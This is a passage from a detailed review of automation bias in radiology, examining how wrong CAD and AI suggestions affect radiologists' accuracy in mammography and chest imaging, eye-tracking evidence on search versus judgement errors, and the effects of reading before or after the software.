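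The 2008 analysis somewhat supports their finding. It rated readers by their average performance with and without CAD, which largely avoids the problem of luck, and still found that the best 10 to 20% did worse with CAD on moderately difficult signs of cancer. But CAD had marked these signs correctly, so following wrong advice cannot be the cause. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted skilled readers, or that these readers had seen so many false marks that they had learned to be less suspicious of anything marked.

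### Wrong BI-RADS categories from a pretend AI

Newer software can suggest a conclusion as well as a place to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when that conclusion is wrong. They used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale for reporting breast images. Category 1 means a normal image, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding that needs an early check, 4 a suspicious finding that usually needs a biopsy, and 5 a finding that is very likely cancer.

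Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size of each group of radiologists and its average experience with mammograms.

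| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct advice would not have shown the difference between a beginner and a specialist. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their deference is understandable, since they rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

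The experiment had no unaided reading, so the fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. Readers were also scored on whether they chose the correct category, and some wrong categories matter little. A radiologist who moves from 5 to 4 has made an error on this test but would still send the woman for a biopsy, while moving from 4 to 2 could mean a missed cancer.

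The error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of software in clinical use, as Sánchez points out, and the readings had no consequences for patients. This doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect of each error, because radiologists who saw so many mistakes may have become suspicious. Software that is nearly always right would earn more trust and leave them less prepared for its rare failures. Planted errors may also differ from real ones, which tend to occur on images that people also find difficult.

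A larger experiment produced a similar gap. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to classify both breasts in 15 cases. The suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion. When they didn't click, they were right 61% of the time. This is only a rough estimate of unaided accuracy, because they chose when to look and may have skipped the advice on easier cases.

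*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI results. Five radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, first alone and then with pretend AI results, which wrongly labelled four lung cancers as normal. The radiologists missed these cancers in about 3% of readings when alone and in 21 to 33% when they saw the wrong result. With four cancers and five readers, the exact figures are uncertain, but the wrong advice clearly led radiologists to miss cancers they had been able to see.

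All these experiments measure how much readers rely on the software while using it, not a lasting loss of skill. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion may still read just as well once the software is off. Many of the readers it misled had also had little chance to lose skill by using such software. Of the 92 radiologists, 71% had never used CAD or AI, and the readers in Taylor's trial had no experience with CAD beforehand.

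### How often software can be wrong and still help

An aid can mislead people badly when it errs and still improve their results, provided that it errs rarely enough. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the software is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and e the share of cases in which it is wrong. The overall change is

g × (1 − e) − l × e

which is positive as long as e is below g ÷ (g + l).

If the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time without advice, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. The aid would therefore help overall if it erred in fewer than a third of cases. Their accuracy would be about 74% at an error rate of 10%, and about 62% at the experiment's rate of 30%, still slightly better than without advice.

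If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 75% of the time alone, right advice raised their accuracy by only about 7 points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 30. The software would therefore make them less accurate overall if its advice were wrong more than about 20% of the time. Specialists may need better software than beginners do, even though they are harder to mislead.

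The next table applies the formula to experiments that measured, or nearly measured, both effects. The first four numeric columns are in percentage points, except for the error rates.

| Experiment and outcome | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Change at 10% errors | Change at 30% errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, signs of cancer called suspicious | 2.0 | 3.7 | +1.4 | +0.3 | 35% |
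| Patient Care, cancers found | 0.4 | 7.3 | −0.4 | −1.9 | 5% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, correct category | 17 | 33 | +12 | +2 | 34% |

The break-even rates differ mainly because correct advice helps by different amounts. CAD that adds almost nothing when it is right has to be nearly perfect to be worth using, while a suggested category can raise accuracy a good deal, so it can be wrong more often and still help. The last row is the least certain because it relies on the 61% accuracy of radiologists who chose not to see the advice.

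A realistic error rate also depends on which cancers one counts. In Taylor's trial, CAD marked 36 of the 40 cancers that ordinary screening had found, an error rate of 10%, but only nine of the 20 interval cancers, an error rate of 55%. A radiologist would find most of the cancers in the first group anyway, so the software is least reliable where readers most need help. In the 2008 analysis, CAD failed on 41% of the 82 less obvious signs. That is above the break-even rate of 35%, and the overall result was a loss, though too small to distinguish from zero.

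Suppose the software misses six of the 60 cancers in the earlier example of 10,000 screened women. Even if the reader's detection rate on those six fell by 25 percentage points, as much as in the 2004 experiment, the reader would miss only one or two more of them. The reader would then have to find two more of the 54 marked cancers to detect more overall than without the software. That seems achievable with good software, since an unaided reader in the example misses nine cancers in all. But the calculation leaves out extra false recalls and weights all cancers equally.

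### Attempts to reduce the bias

Thomas Dratsch proposes several safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Software could show a confidence level for each suggestion or give its advice at a different time. Radiologists could learn how the software produces its suggestions, and hospitals could make sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions.

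Some evidence supports showing radiologists how certain the software is. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, asked four radiologists to judge whether 200 suspicious lesions were cancer. Their accuracy stayed at about 75% when they saw a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the software, and rose to 77.8% when they also saw the software's prediction and its certainty. All four said that the certainty affected their trust, but it always appeared with the prediction, so its separate effect on accuracy is unknown.

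A more direct approach is to tell radiologists when to disregard the software. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented in late 2026. It sorts the AI's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was about 95% with this system, 73% with ordinary AI and 62% with no AI.

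These gains are large, but the test was very unlike ordinary screening, since about a third of the cases that unaided readers cleared were cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the methods. Such a large rise in sensitivity at similar specificity would normally raise the AUC, so the study may have been too small to measure these differences well. Bahl calls for larger studies. The approach also depends on the software detecting its own errors. If it labels a missed cancer a reliable negative, a radiologist could be even less likely to look again.

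In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, half of the trainees saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one, so the difficulty of the case could not explain any difference in their answers. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step 77% of the time with correct estimates and 45% with wrong ones. Advanced trainees chose it about 90% of the time with either.

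Explanations have helped less. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heatmap, some a heatmap with a chart of the features behind the suggestion, and others no explanation. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so it had little chance to help. In the chest X-ray experiment, readers missed 21% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when it drew boxes around suspicious areas, compared with 33% without boxes. These cancers had no boxes themselves. Bernstein's team suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice might also explain the improvement.

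Accountability can make radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. When the AI wrongly called a healthy X-ray abnormal, radiologists agreed with it 86% of the time if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would not. A radiologist who contradicts a recorded AI result has more to explain if the AI proves right. Holding people accountable for their decisions may therefore encourage agreement unless they also have to justify following the software.

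Brief warnings have not helped much either. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed different groups of radiologists a video about AI's weaknesses, a video about its strengths, both, or neither, and found no significant effect on errors. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a study of lung scans, the type of introductory tutorial did not significantly change how radiologists used the AI's advice.

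The effect of longer training is harder to judge. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In the 2026 breast experiment, the advanced trainees had completed a dedicated period of breast imaging, and they resisted wrong estimates far better than their juniors. However, they also had more years of training, and the trainees read descriptions instead of images. Still, the result suggests that knowing breast imaging well may protect a reader more than a warning about AI does.

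## Eye-tracking studies of readers shown computer marks

Recording where readers look can partly distinguish the unmarked cancers they overlook from those they see and dismiss, which recall decisions alone cannot do.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker shines invisible light at the eye and films its reflection from the cornea. The position of the reflection relative to the pupil shows where on the screen the person is looking. Eyes jump from place to place across a picture, and each pause between jumps is called a fixation. In a Dutch study that Gommers reports, the tracker sampled gaze 60 times a second, and the software classified gaze as a fixation when it moved slower than 30 degrees of visual angle per second. One degree is a little over a centimetre on a screen 67 cm away.

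Researchers calculate several measures from the fixations. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on an area, such as the tumour. Time to first fixation is how long the eyes take to reach that area. Coverage is the share of the breast that falls inside circles drawn around every fixation, each roughly the size of the area a person sees in useful detail.

Asking readers where they looked would not work. Drew and Williams, in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (2017), cite an experiment in which people who had viewed a scene for three seconds were no better at marking where they had looked than at guessing where somebody else had looked.

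Researchers use eye tracking to divide missed cancers into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looks at the tumour. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly and apparently doesn't register it as suspicious. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer but still clears the woman. Gommers's team separated recognition errors from decision errors at one second of dwell time.

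That cut-off is a convention, since a reader can deliberately dismiss a spot in half a second or rest their eyes near a tumour without noticing it. Gommers's team tried cut-offs from zero to two seconds and found no significant effect of AI at any of them. Classifying a miss as a search error is also uncertain, because people can notice things at the edge of their vision. The frequency of search errors seems to depend on the task. Drew and Williams report that readers never looked directly at about a third of the nodules they missed in lung cancer screening, while in Gommers's study the figure for unaided mammogram readers was 13%.

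### Marks and search in untrained observers

Much of the early evidence comes from people with no medical training, who are easier to recruit in large numbers. In 2012 Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe asked 47 such people to find targets hidden in noisy artificial images. Some saw marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, and others saw no marks.

In the first of two experiments, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets when there were no marks. In the second experiment, the marks helped people tell whether an item was a target. They didn't improve overall performance, and they didn't significantly increase misses of unmarked targets. People with marks searched less of the image in both experiments. Searching less therefore doesn't always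 mean more misses, although each experiment had only about two dozen people, so a modest increase in misses could have gone undetected in the second.

Half of the images in that early work contained a target, whereas fewer than one in a hundred screening mammograms contains a cancer. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, therefore tested marks when targets were rare. People searched for a letter T among letter Ls, and in the low-prevalence condition only 10% of the displays contained a T. A missing mark impaired detection more in that condition than when targets were common. Experiments with many cancers may therefore understate how much computer marks impair detection of unmarked cancers in real screening. However, searching for a letter is very different from reading a mammogram, and these observers had no expertise to rely on.

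### Dutch radiologists with mostly correct AI

Gommers's team had 12 Dutch screening radiologists, with 4 to 32 years of experience, read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. The software, Transpara, showed an overall risk category as soon as a radiologist opened a case. The radiologist could press a button to display marks on suspicious areas, each with a score from 1 to 100.

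The radiologists discriminated better with AI, as their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time hardly changed. They looked at less of the breast, with coverage falling from 11.1% to 9.5%, but dwell time on the tumours rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Radiologists also use peripheral vision, so low coverage doesn't mean they ignored the rest of the image. Experienced readers usually cover less of an image than beginners do.

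The radiologists did not look at the tumour sooner with AI. They took 3.4 seconds to reach it without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that chance could explain. Gommers suggests that they began with their usual search and turned to the marked areas only after pressing the button. Consistent with this, coverage was 7.5% before the marks appeared and 4.7% afterwards.

Across 900 readings of cancers, misses fell from 165 to 115. The next table converts the published percentages for each kind of miss into approximate counts.

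| What happened to the missed cancer | Misses without AI | Misses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at | 21 | 10 |
| Looked at for up to one second | 50 | 24 |
| Looked at for longer and dismissed | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

Search and recognition errors roughly halved, while decision errors fell by only about one in seven. This would fit if marks help radiologists notice a tumour more than they help them reconsider one they have already judged harmless. The result is only weak evidence for that explanation, because neither the overall fall in misses nor the change in the mix of errors was statistically significant.

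This study provides little evidence about what happens when the software fails, because it seldom did. The software gave 59 of the 75 cancers its highest risk category and none its lowest. Four cancers received the second-lowest category, and radiologists recalled these in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. One of the four was an ill-defined mass in a 50-year-old woman. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when reading without AI, but four did after seeing its assessment.

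The radiologists also spent less time on the mammograms in the lowest category, about 20 seconds instead of 25. All of those women were healthy, so the shorter reading time did no harm here, and specificity on their images rose from 94% to 98%. In a screening programme, most mammograms would fall into this category, and radiologists would also spend less time on any cancer that the software wrongly put there.

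### British readers when the AI misses the cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham chose 60 mammograms, deliberately including many that a commercial AI program made by Lunit had read wrongly. The program had correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, placed false prompts on the images of 14 healthy women and left those of six healthy women unmarked. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the set without AI and again with it six weeks later.

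On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. The same people read the same images both times, so neither the difficulty of these cancers nor a difference between groups of readers can explain the fall. A difference between groups might explain the fall in the 2004 CAD experiment.

Median specificity on the 14 falsely prompted cases unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. A typical reader cleared three of these healthy women without the AI and five or six with it. The images were evidently difficult, since readers wrongly recalled most of the women even without a prompt.

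The scores on the prompts may explain why false prompts did so little harm. The software displayed a prompt for any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three false prompts, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on her images for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. A reader who is worried about a spot may find a score of 10 or 35 reassuring. A "false positive" in this experiment could be a much weaker warning than the wrong BI-RADS categories that Dratsch and colleagues presented.

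The readers' eye movements changed only slightly with AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues report this change for the falsely prompted cases, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Reading time rose with the number of prompts, from a median of 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

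### Looking less or judging differently

Hall (2026) writes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's team believe "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led readers to overlook the unmarked cancers. Filippo Pesapane, in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also uses the eye-tracking data to explain the fall in sensitivity.

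The sizes of the two changes make this doubtful. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, or roughly one fixation fewer in a 30-second reading, but the typical reader failed to recall almost half of the cancers they had previously found. If readers failed to recall these cancers only because they didn't look at them, they would have had to stop looking at about a third of the 14 cancers while making nearly as many fixations as before.

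The prompts could have drawn readers' eyes to the wrong places without much changing the fixation rate averaged over the whole image, because a reader could make the same number of fixations but direct them at false prompts instead of the tumour. Measuring how often readers looked at the cancers they recalled alone but cleared with the AI would settle the question. If they usually looked at those cancers for more than a second, they mostly erred in judgement.

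With AI, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had falsely prompted. For the healthy women, the median recall rate fell from 79% to 61%. If readers had raised their decision threshold by the same amount for the missed cancers, sensitivity on those would have fallen from 71% to about 52% without any change in search. A higher threshold could account for around 20 points of the 32-point fall in sensitivity. This rough calculation uses medians from 14 images of each kind and assumes that the threshold moved equally for both. It may not have, because low scores on the false prompts may have reassured readers about those images alone.

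Other eye-tracking evidence suggests that judgement matters more than search. More than half of the misses in Gommers's study were decision errors, even without AI. Marks reduced search in both of the 2012 experiments but clearly raised misses of unmarked targets in only one. Drew and Williams tried to make people search more thoroughly. Across six experiments, 109 untrained people looked for faint targets in outdoor scenes or in textures resembling mammograms. In one version, a grey mask covered the picture and faded only where the person looked. This made the search much slower but no more accurate.

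In another version, people gave an answer, then saw the ten of the picture's 24 areas they had looked at the least highlighted, and could change their answer. Accuracy improved, but not when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more targets. The highlighted areas contained the target in only about 8% of the pictures that had one, so people had usually already looked near it.

The evidence makes poorer judgement the more likely main cause of the Nottingham result, though less thorough search probably contributed. The two may be hard to separate in practice. A reader who sees an unmarked shadow and trusts the software may quickly decide that it isn't worth a longer look. An eye tracker would record a short dwell time, and researchers would classify the miss as a recognition error, even though trust in the software had caused it.

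### Session order, case mix and sample size

Every reader in the Dutch and British experiments did the unaided session first. People may look less carefully at images they have already seen, even if they don't consciously remember them. A Japanese study suggests this could matter. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules on 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes they believed came from an AI and then, at least two weeks later, without boxes.

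When the boxes correctly marked nodules, the radiologists covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes, and took about five seconds longer. In Gommers's study, by contrast, the prompts reduced coverage. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of prompts depends on the type of image and the task. But readers in both studies covered less of the image in their second session, so repetition might account for some of the change in each.

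Repetition can't easily explain all the results. Dwell time on the lesion rose with the aid in both studies, though one used it in the second session and the other in the first. Gommers's radiologists were also no faster the second time, so they had not simply become impatient. Hall reports that readers' fixations in the Nottingham experiment changed only when the AI's suggestions were false, whereas a general loss of care should have affected every kind of case. This evidence is limited because the set contained only six healthy cases without a prompt, and a small change could have gone unnoticed. Assigning half of the readers to start with the AI would have largely separated its effect from that of repetition.

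The case mix also differed from that in screening. Two-thirds of the Nottingham mammograms showed cancer, and the software had missed 35% of those cancers and put false prompts on the mammograms of 70% of the healthy women. So many errors may have made readers wary, as with the pretend AI of Dratsch and colleagues, and so made the fall in sensitivity smaller. On the other hand, Taib's team chose cancers that readers could often find without help. The cancers that software misses in real screening would probably include more that no reader would have found anyway, so the missing prompts would reduce sensitivity less.

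Averages from so few readers can hide large differences between them. Matsumoto and colleagues left 12 of the nodules without a box and put no other boxes on those X-rays. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without boxes but only two when boxes were in use. The other two did slightly better with boxes in use, finding eight instead of seven and seven instead of five. The radiologist who did worse had agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, in 95% of all cases. Three readers are too few to show how common such a radiologist is, but having one in a clinic could matter more than a small average effect.

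The Nottingham readers also had little experience with AI, so their lower sensitivity reflects reliance on the software, not a loss of unaided skill.

### Displays that leave the search to the reader

One way to protect the reader's own search is to hide the marks until the reader asks for them. In experiments by Drew and colleagues in 2020, some people could click on a suspicious area to see the computer's assessment of it. On targets the computer would have left unmarked, they did no worse than people who had no aid. This makes sense because they had to find something suspicious before the computer could influence them. That requirement also meant the computer could not alert them to a target they had overlooked.

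Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, points out that Drew's team never directly compared marks on request with marks that appear automatically. An earlier comparison by Hupse and colleagues favoured marks on request for finding masses in mammograms, but cancers were common in that study and readers saw some images more than once. Kunar compared the two methods directly with rare targets, using 20 untrained students and real mammograms with cancers pasted in. When the students could choose whether to see the marks, they did so in only 34% of trials, which limited how much the marks could help or harm their reading.

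As a compromise, Gommers's team showed radiologists the risk category immediately and the marks only on request. They think this helped radiologists keep their own search habits. The study had no group that saw the marks from the start, so it can't show that providing them only on request had this effect. The category could still influence radiologists before they began searching, and a low one might shorten the search even with no marks on the image.

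Readers who know that computer marks will follow may search an image less thoroughly even before the marks appear. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, using non-expert observers and a task modelled on breast screening. According to Kunar, the observers covered less of the image in their first search when CAD was to follow than when they had no CAD. Radiologists might be more disciplined, but the result supports the suspicion that second-reader studies underestimate how well people read alone.

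Graded marks use a score or a colour to show how suspicious the software rates an area, whereas ordinary marks look the same for everything above a cut-off. Grading lets a reader treat a weak prompt differently from a strong one, which may be why the Nottingham readers coped with false prompts. But when the software misses a cancer completely, there is no mark to grade, so a graded display looks the same as an ordinary one.

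Software makers could lower the cut-off so that fewer cancers go unmarked. Taib's team want them to give priority to avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but without adding prompts, which would slow reading. Meeting both aims requires better software, because lowering the cut-off in any given program produces more prompts, both true and false.

Another option, which Gommers supports in an RSNA press release, is to withhold the AI's output when it is unlikely to help. The software would then influence fewer readings, provided that readers do not learn to treat the absence of output as a sign that the case is normal.

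## Experiments on whether the reader looks before or after the computer

Second-reader use also leaves the first search to the radiologist. The FDA approved CAD for this use, and Kunar notes that the agency requires American readers to view a mammogram alone before turning CAD on. In theory, CAD's marks can then only add to what the radiologist has found.

That reasoning depends on the radiologist searching as carefully as they would without the software, and not dropping a suspicion because the software left the spot unmarked. The radiologist must also be willing to revise a decision after seeing the marks, or the marks will add nothing.

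Concurrent use is attractive mainly because it saves time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that manufacturers have validated most commercial programs for concurrent or second-reader use. It cites several studies in which concurrent use was faster and only slightly less accurate, but describes the evidence on lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) as limited and mixed.

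### Why independent errors matter

Suppose that a radiologist and a program each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors are unrelated, the program misses 20% of the cancers that the radiologist misses, so together they miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same cancers, together they still miss 20%, and the program has added nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

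where m is the miss rate of each and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12% together. In the earlier example of 60 cancers, the pair would miss two or three cancers with unrelated errors, about seven with a correlation of 0.5, and 12 with identical errors.

A radiologist and a computer program will inevitably miss some of the same cancers, as two radiologists would, and showing the radiologist the program's output first can increase the number they both miss. If the program leaves 20% of cancers unmarked, and the absence of a mark raises the radiologist's miss rate on those cancers from 20% to 50%, the two together miss 10% of all cancers instead of 4%.

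An Italian experiment shows how much errors overlap in practice. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, had 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, first alone and then, at least 15 days later, with the AI's output on the screen. The researchers also simulated double reading by pairing each radiologist's unaided decisions with a colleague's or with the AI's, and counting a case as a recall if either flagged it. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the average sensitivity and specificity.

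| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% | 1.83 |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% | 2.21 |
| Radiologist with AI on the screen | 84.5% | 91.8% | 2.41 |
| Two radiologists, either can recall | 87.4% | 84.0% | 2.14 |
| Radiologist and AI, either can recall | 91.8% | 83.0% | 2.35 |

If their errors had been unrelated, a radiologist and the AI would together have missed about 5% of the cancers, but they missed 8.2%. Two radiologists would have missed about 9.5% and actually missed 12.6%. Shared errors therefore raised the miss rate by about three percentage points in both cases. Pairing a radiologist with the AI worked better than pairing two radiologists because the AI alone missed fewer cancers than a second radiologist did, not because its errors were more independent.

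Radiologists with the AI on the screen missed 15.5% of cancers, nearly twice as many as the simulated pair of radiologist and AI. But the simulated pair also flagged about twice as many healthy breasts, and its d′ was no higher. Most of the difference therefore comes from the pair's lower threshold for recall, so these results don't show that concurrent use made the radiologists worse at telling cancer from normal.

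A real screening programme would send disagreements to arbitration, which reduces false recalls but can also miss cancers. AuntMinnie's *Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?* reports that on 40,688 mammograms, one reader had a sensitivity of 89.4% and the AI 85.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed only 1.5% of cancers, but the combined reading missed 5%. The combined reading also had a higher specificity than the reader or the AI alone, so it evidently included some way of settling disagreements, which may have dismissed cancers that only one of them had flagged.

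Chest imaging gives conflicting evidence on whether CAD or a second radiologist helps a reader more. In *Pulmonary Nodules on Multi Detector* (2004), a study of CT scans, CAD agreed with radiologists less than they agreed with each other, and it added more nodules than a second radiologist did. On chest X-rays, however, AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports that average sensitivity rose from 64% for one reader to 68% with CAD and 73% with a second human reader. CAD alone had a sensitivity of only 35% at comparable specificity, which limits its usefulness as a second reader even if its errors differ from a radiologist's.

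### Marks at once or on request

Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested how the timing of AI support affects automation bias in mammography. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, under three conditions. One condition had no AI. Another showed the AI's overall risk category immediately, but the radiologists had to press a button to see marks on suspicious areas. The third showed everything immediately. Each radiologist completed the conditions in a random order, with at least 18 days between sessions, so repetition is less of a problem than in the eye-tracking experiments.

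The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's real errors. They counted its result as wrong if it scored a cancer below 43 out of 100 or a healthy case at 43 or above. It was wrong in 48 cases. Judging from the published percentages, these were nine cancers and 39 healthy women.

| Outcome | No AI | Marks on request | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 cases | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
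| AUC, AI right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, AI wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Cancers recalled, AI right | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Cancers recalled, AI wrong | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Healthy women cleared, AI right | 88.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Healthy women cleared, AI wrong | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Average reading time | 32 seconds | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |

With either form of AI support, the radiologists discriminated better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the cases the AI got wrong, their AUC was only 0.383 even without AI support. An AUC below 0.5 means that they found the healthy cases more suspicious than the cancers, which happened because the cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people. Seeing the AI's wrong result lowered the AUC further, to 0.230 or 0.213 depending on the form of support.

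The timing of the marks made no significant difference to AUC, sensitivity, specificity or reading time. When marks came on request, radiologists recalled more of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 16 against 10 in 81 readings. It is also hard to see how the button could have helped with these cancers, because a score below 43 produced a low risk category and no marks. The radiologists therefore saw the same category in both conditions and had no marks to reveal.

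This experiment therefore compared two kinds of concurrent use and did not test second-reader use. All nine radiologists wanted AI support, and seven preferred marks on request. Three of those seven also wanted the risk category hidden until they asked for it, which would have been closer to second-reader use.

### Time and detection in chest imaging

Researchers have compared the two orders more directly on lung CT scans. In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT* (Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, 2013), six radiologists read 50 scans containing 207 nodules, once in each order. Concurrent reading took an average of 132 seconds per scan, and second-reader use took 210. Overall detection performance, on a scale similar to AUC, was 0.70 for concurrent reading and 0.72 for second-reader use, a difference that chance could explain.

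In a University of Verona study, sensitivity was highest when radiologists used CAD second, but reading took significantly longer, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*. The journalist Erik Ridley reported from a 2022 congress that both orders improved nodule detection in a later study co-authored by researchers at the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers.

Concurrent use generally improves average results too. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest CT and X-ray research, lists readers' sensitivity with and without concurrent AI in 12 studies, and it was higher with AI in 11 and unchanged in the other. Reading first is therefore preferable only if it helps readers detect still more or limits the harm when the software is wrong.

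### Whether readers revise their first decision

Reading first can make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and the other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing them.

When the AI flagged an abnormality, readers who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. For the abnormalities on which experts usually agree, accuracy with correct advice was 96% for readers who saw it from the start and 94% for those who answered first. With wrong advice, accuracy was 62% and 66%, respectively. Answering first may therefore have partly protected readers from bad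 advice but made good advice somewhat less helpful, though the groups were small and contained different people.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They should probably have revised more. The AI was correct on 94% of all answers and these radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on about 11%. Each abnormality was either present or absent, so one of them was right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that it was the AI roughly two-thirds of the time. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

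Doctors looking for lung nodules were more willing to revise. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader*, Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2025) had 15 doctors read 300 chest X-rays alone and then immediately again with AI. Sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, so the doctors caught about four in ten of the cases they had first missed, while specificity hardly changed. Doctors may find it easier to accept a mark on a nodule they overlooked than to reverse a judgement about something they already considered. But a second look without AI might also have found some of the nodules, and the study had no group that used AI from the start.

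In a further experiment, Kunar compared the two orders directly with 20 untrained students. Each condition used 1,000 mammogram images, and one in ten showed a cancer. The students missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and then saw CAD's marks, and 29% when the marks were there from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly.

The advantage of searching first came mostly from cancers on images where CAD had marked the wrong place. When CAD had marked the cancer correctly, searching first raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%. Some students apparently kept to their first answer despite a correct mark, much as the single readers in CADET II dismissed correct marks. CAD correctly marked only 60% of the cancers in this experiment, so searching first would have less of an overall advantage with software that marked more of them correctly.

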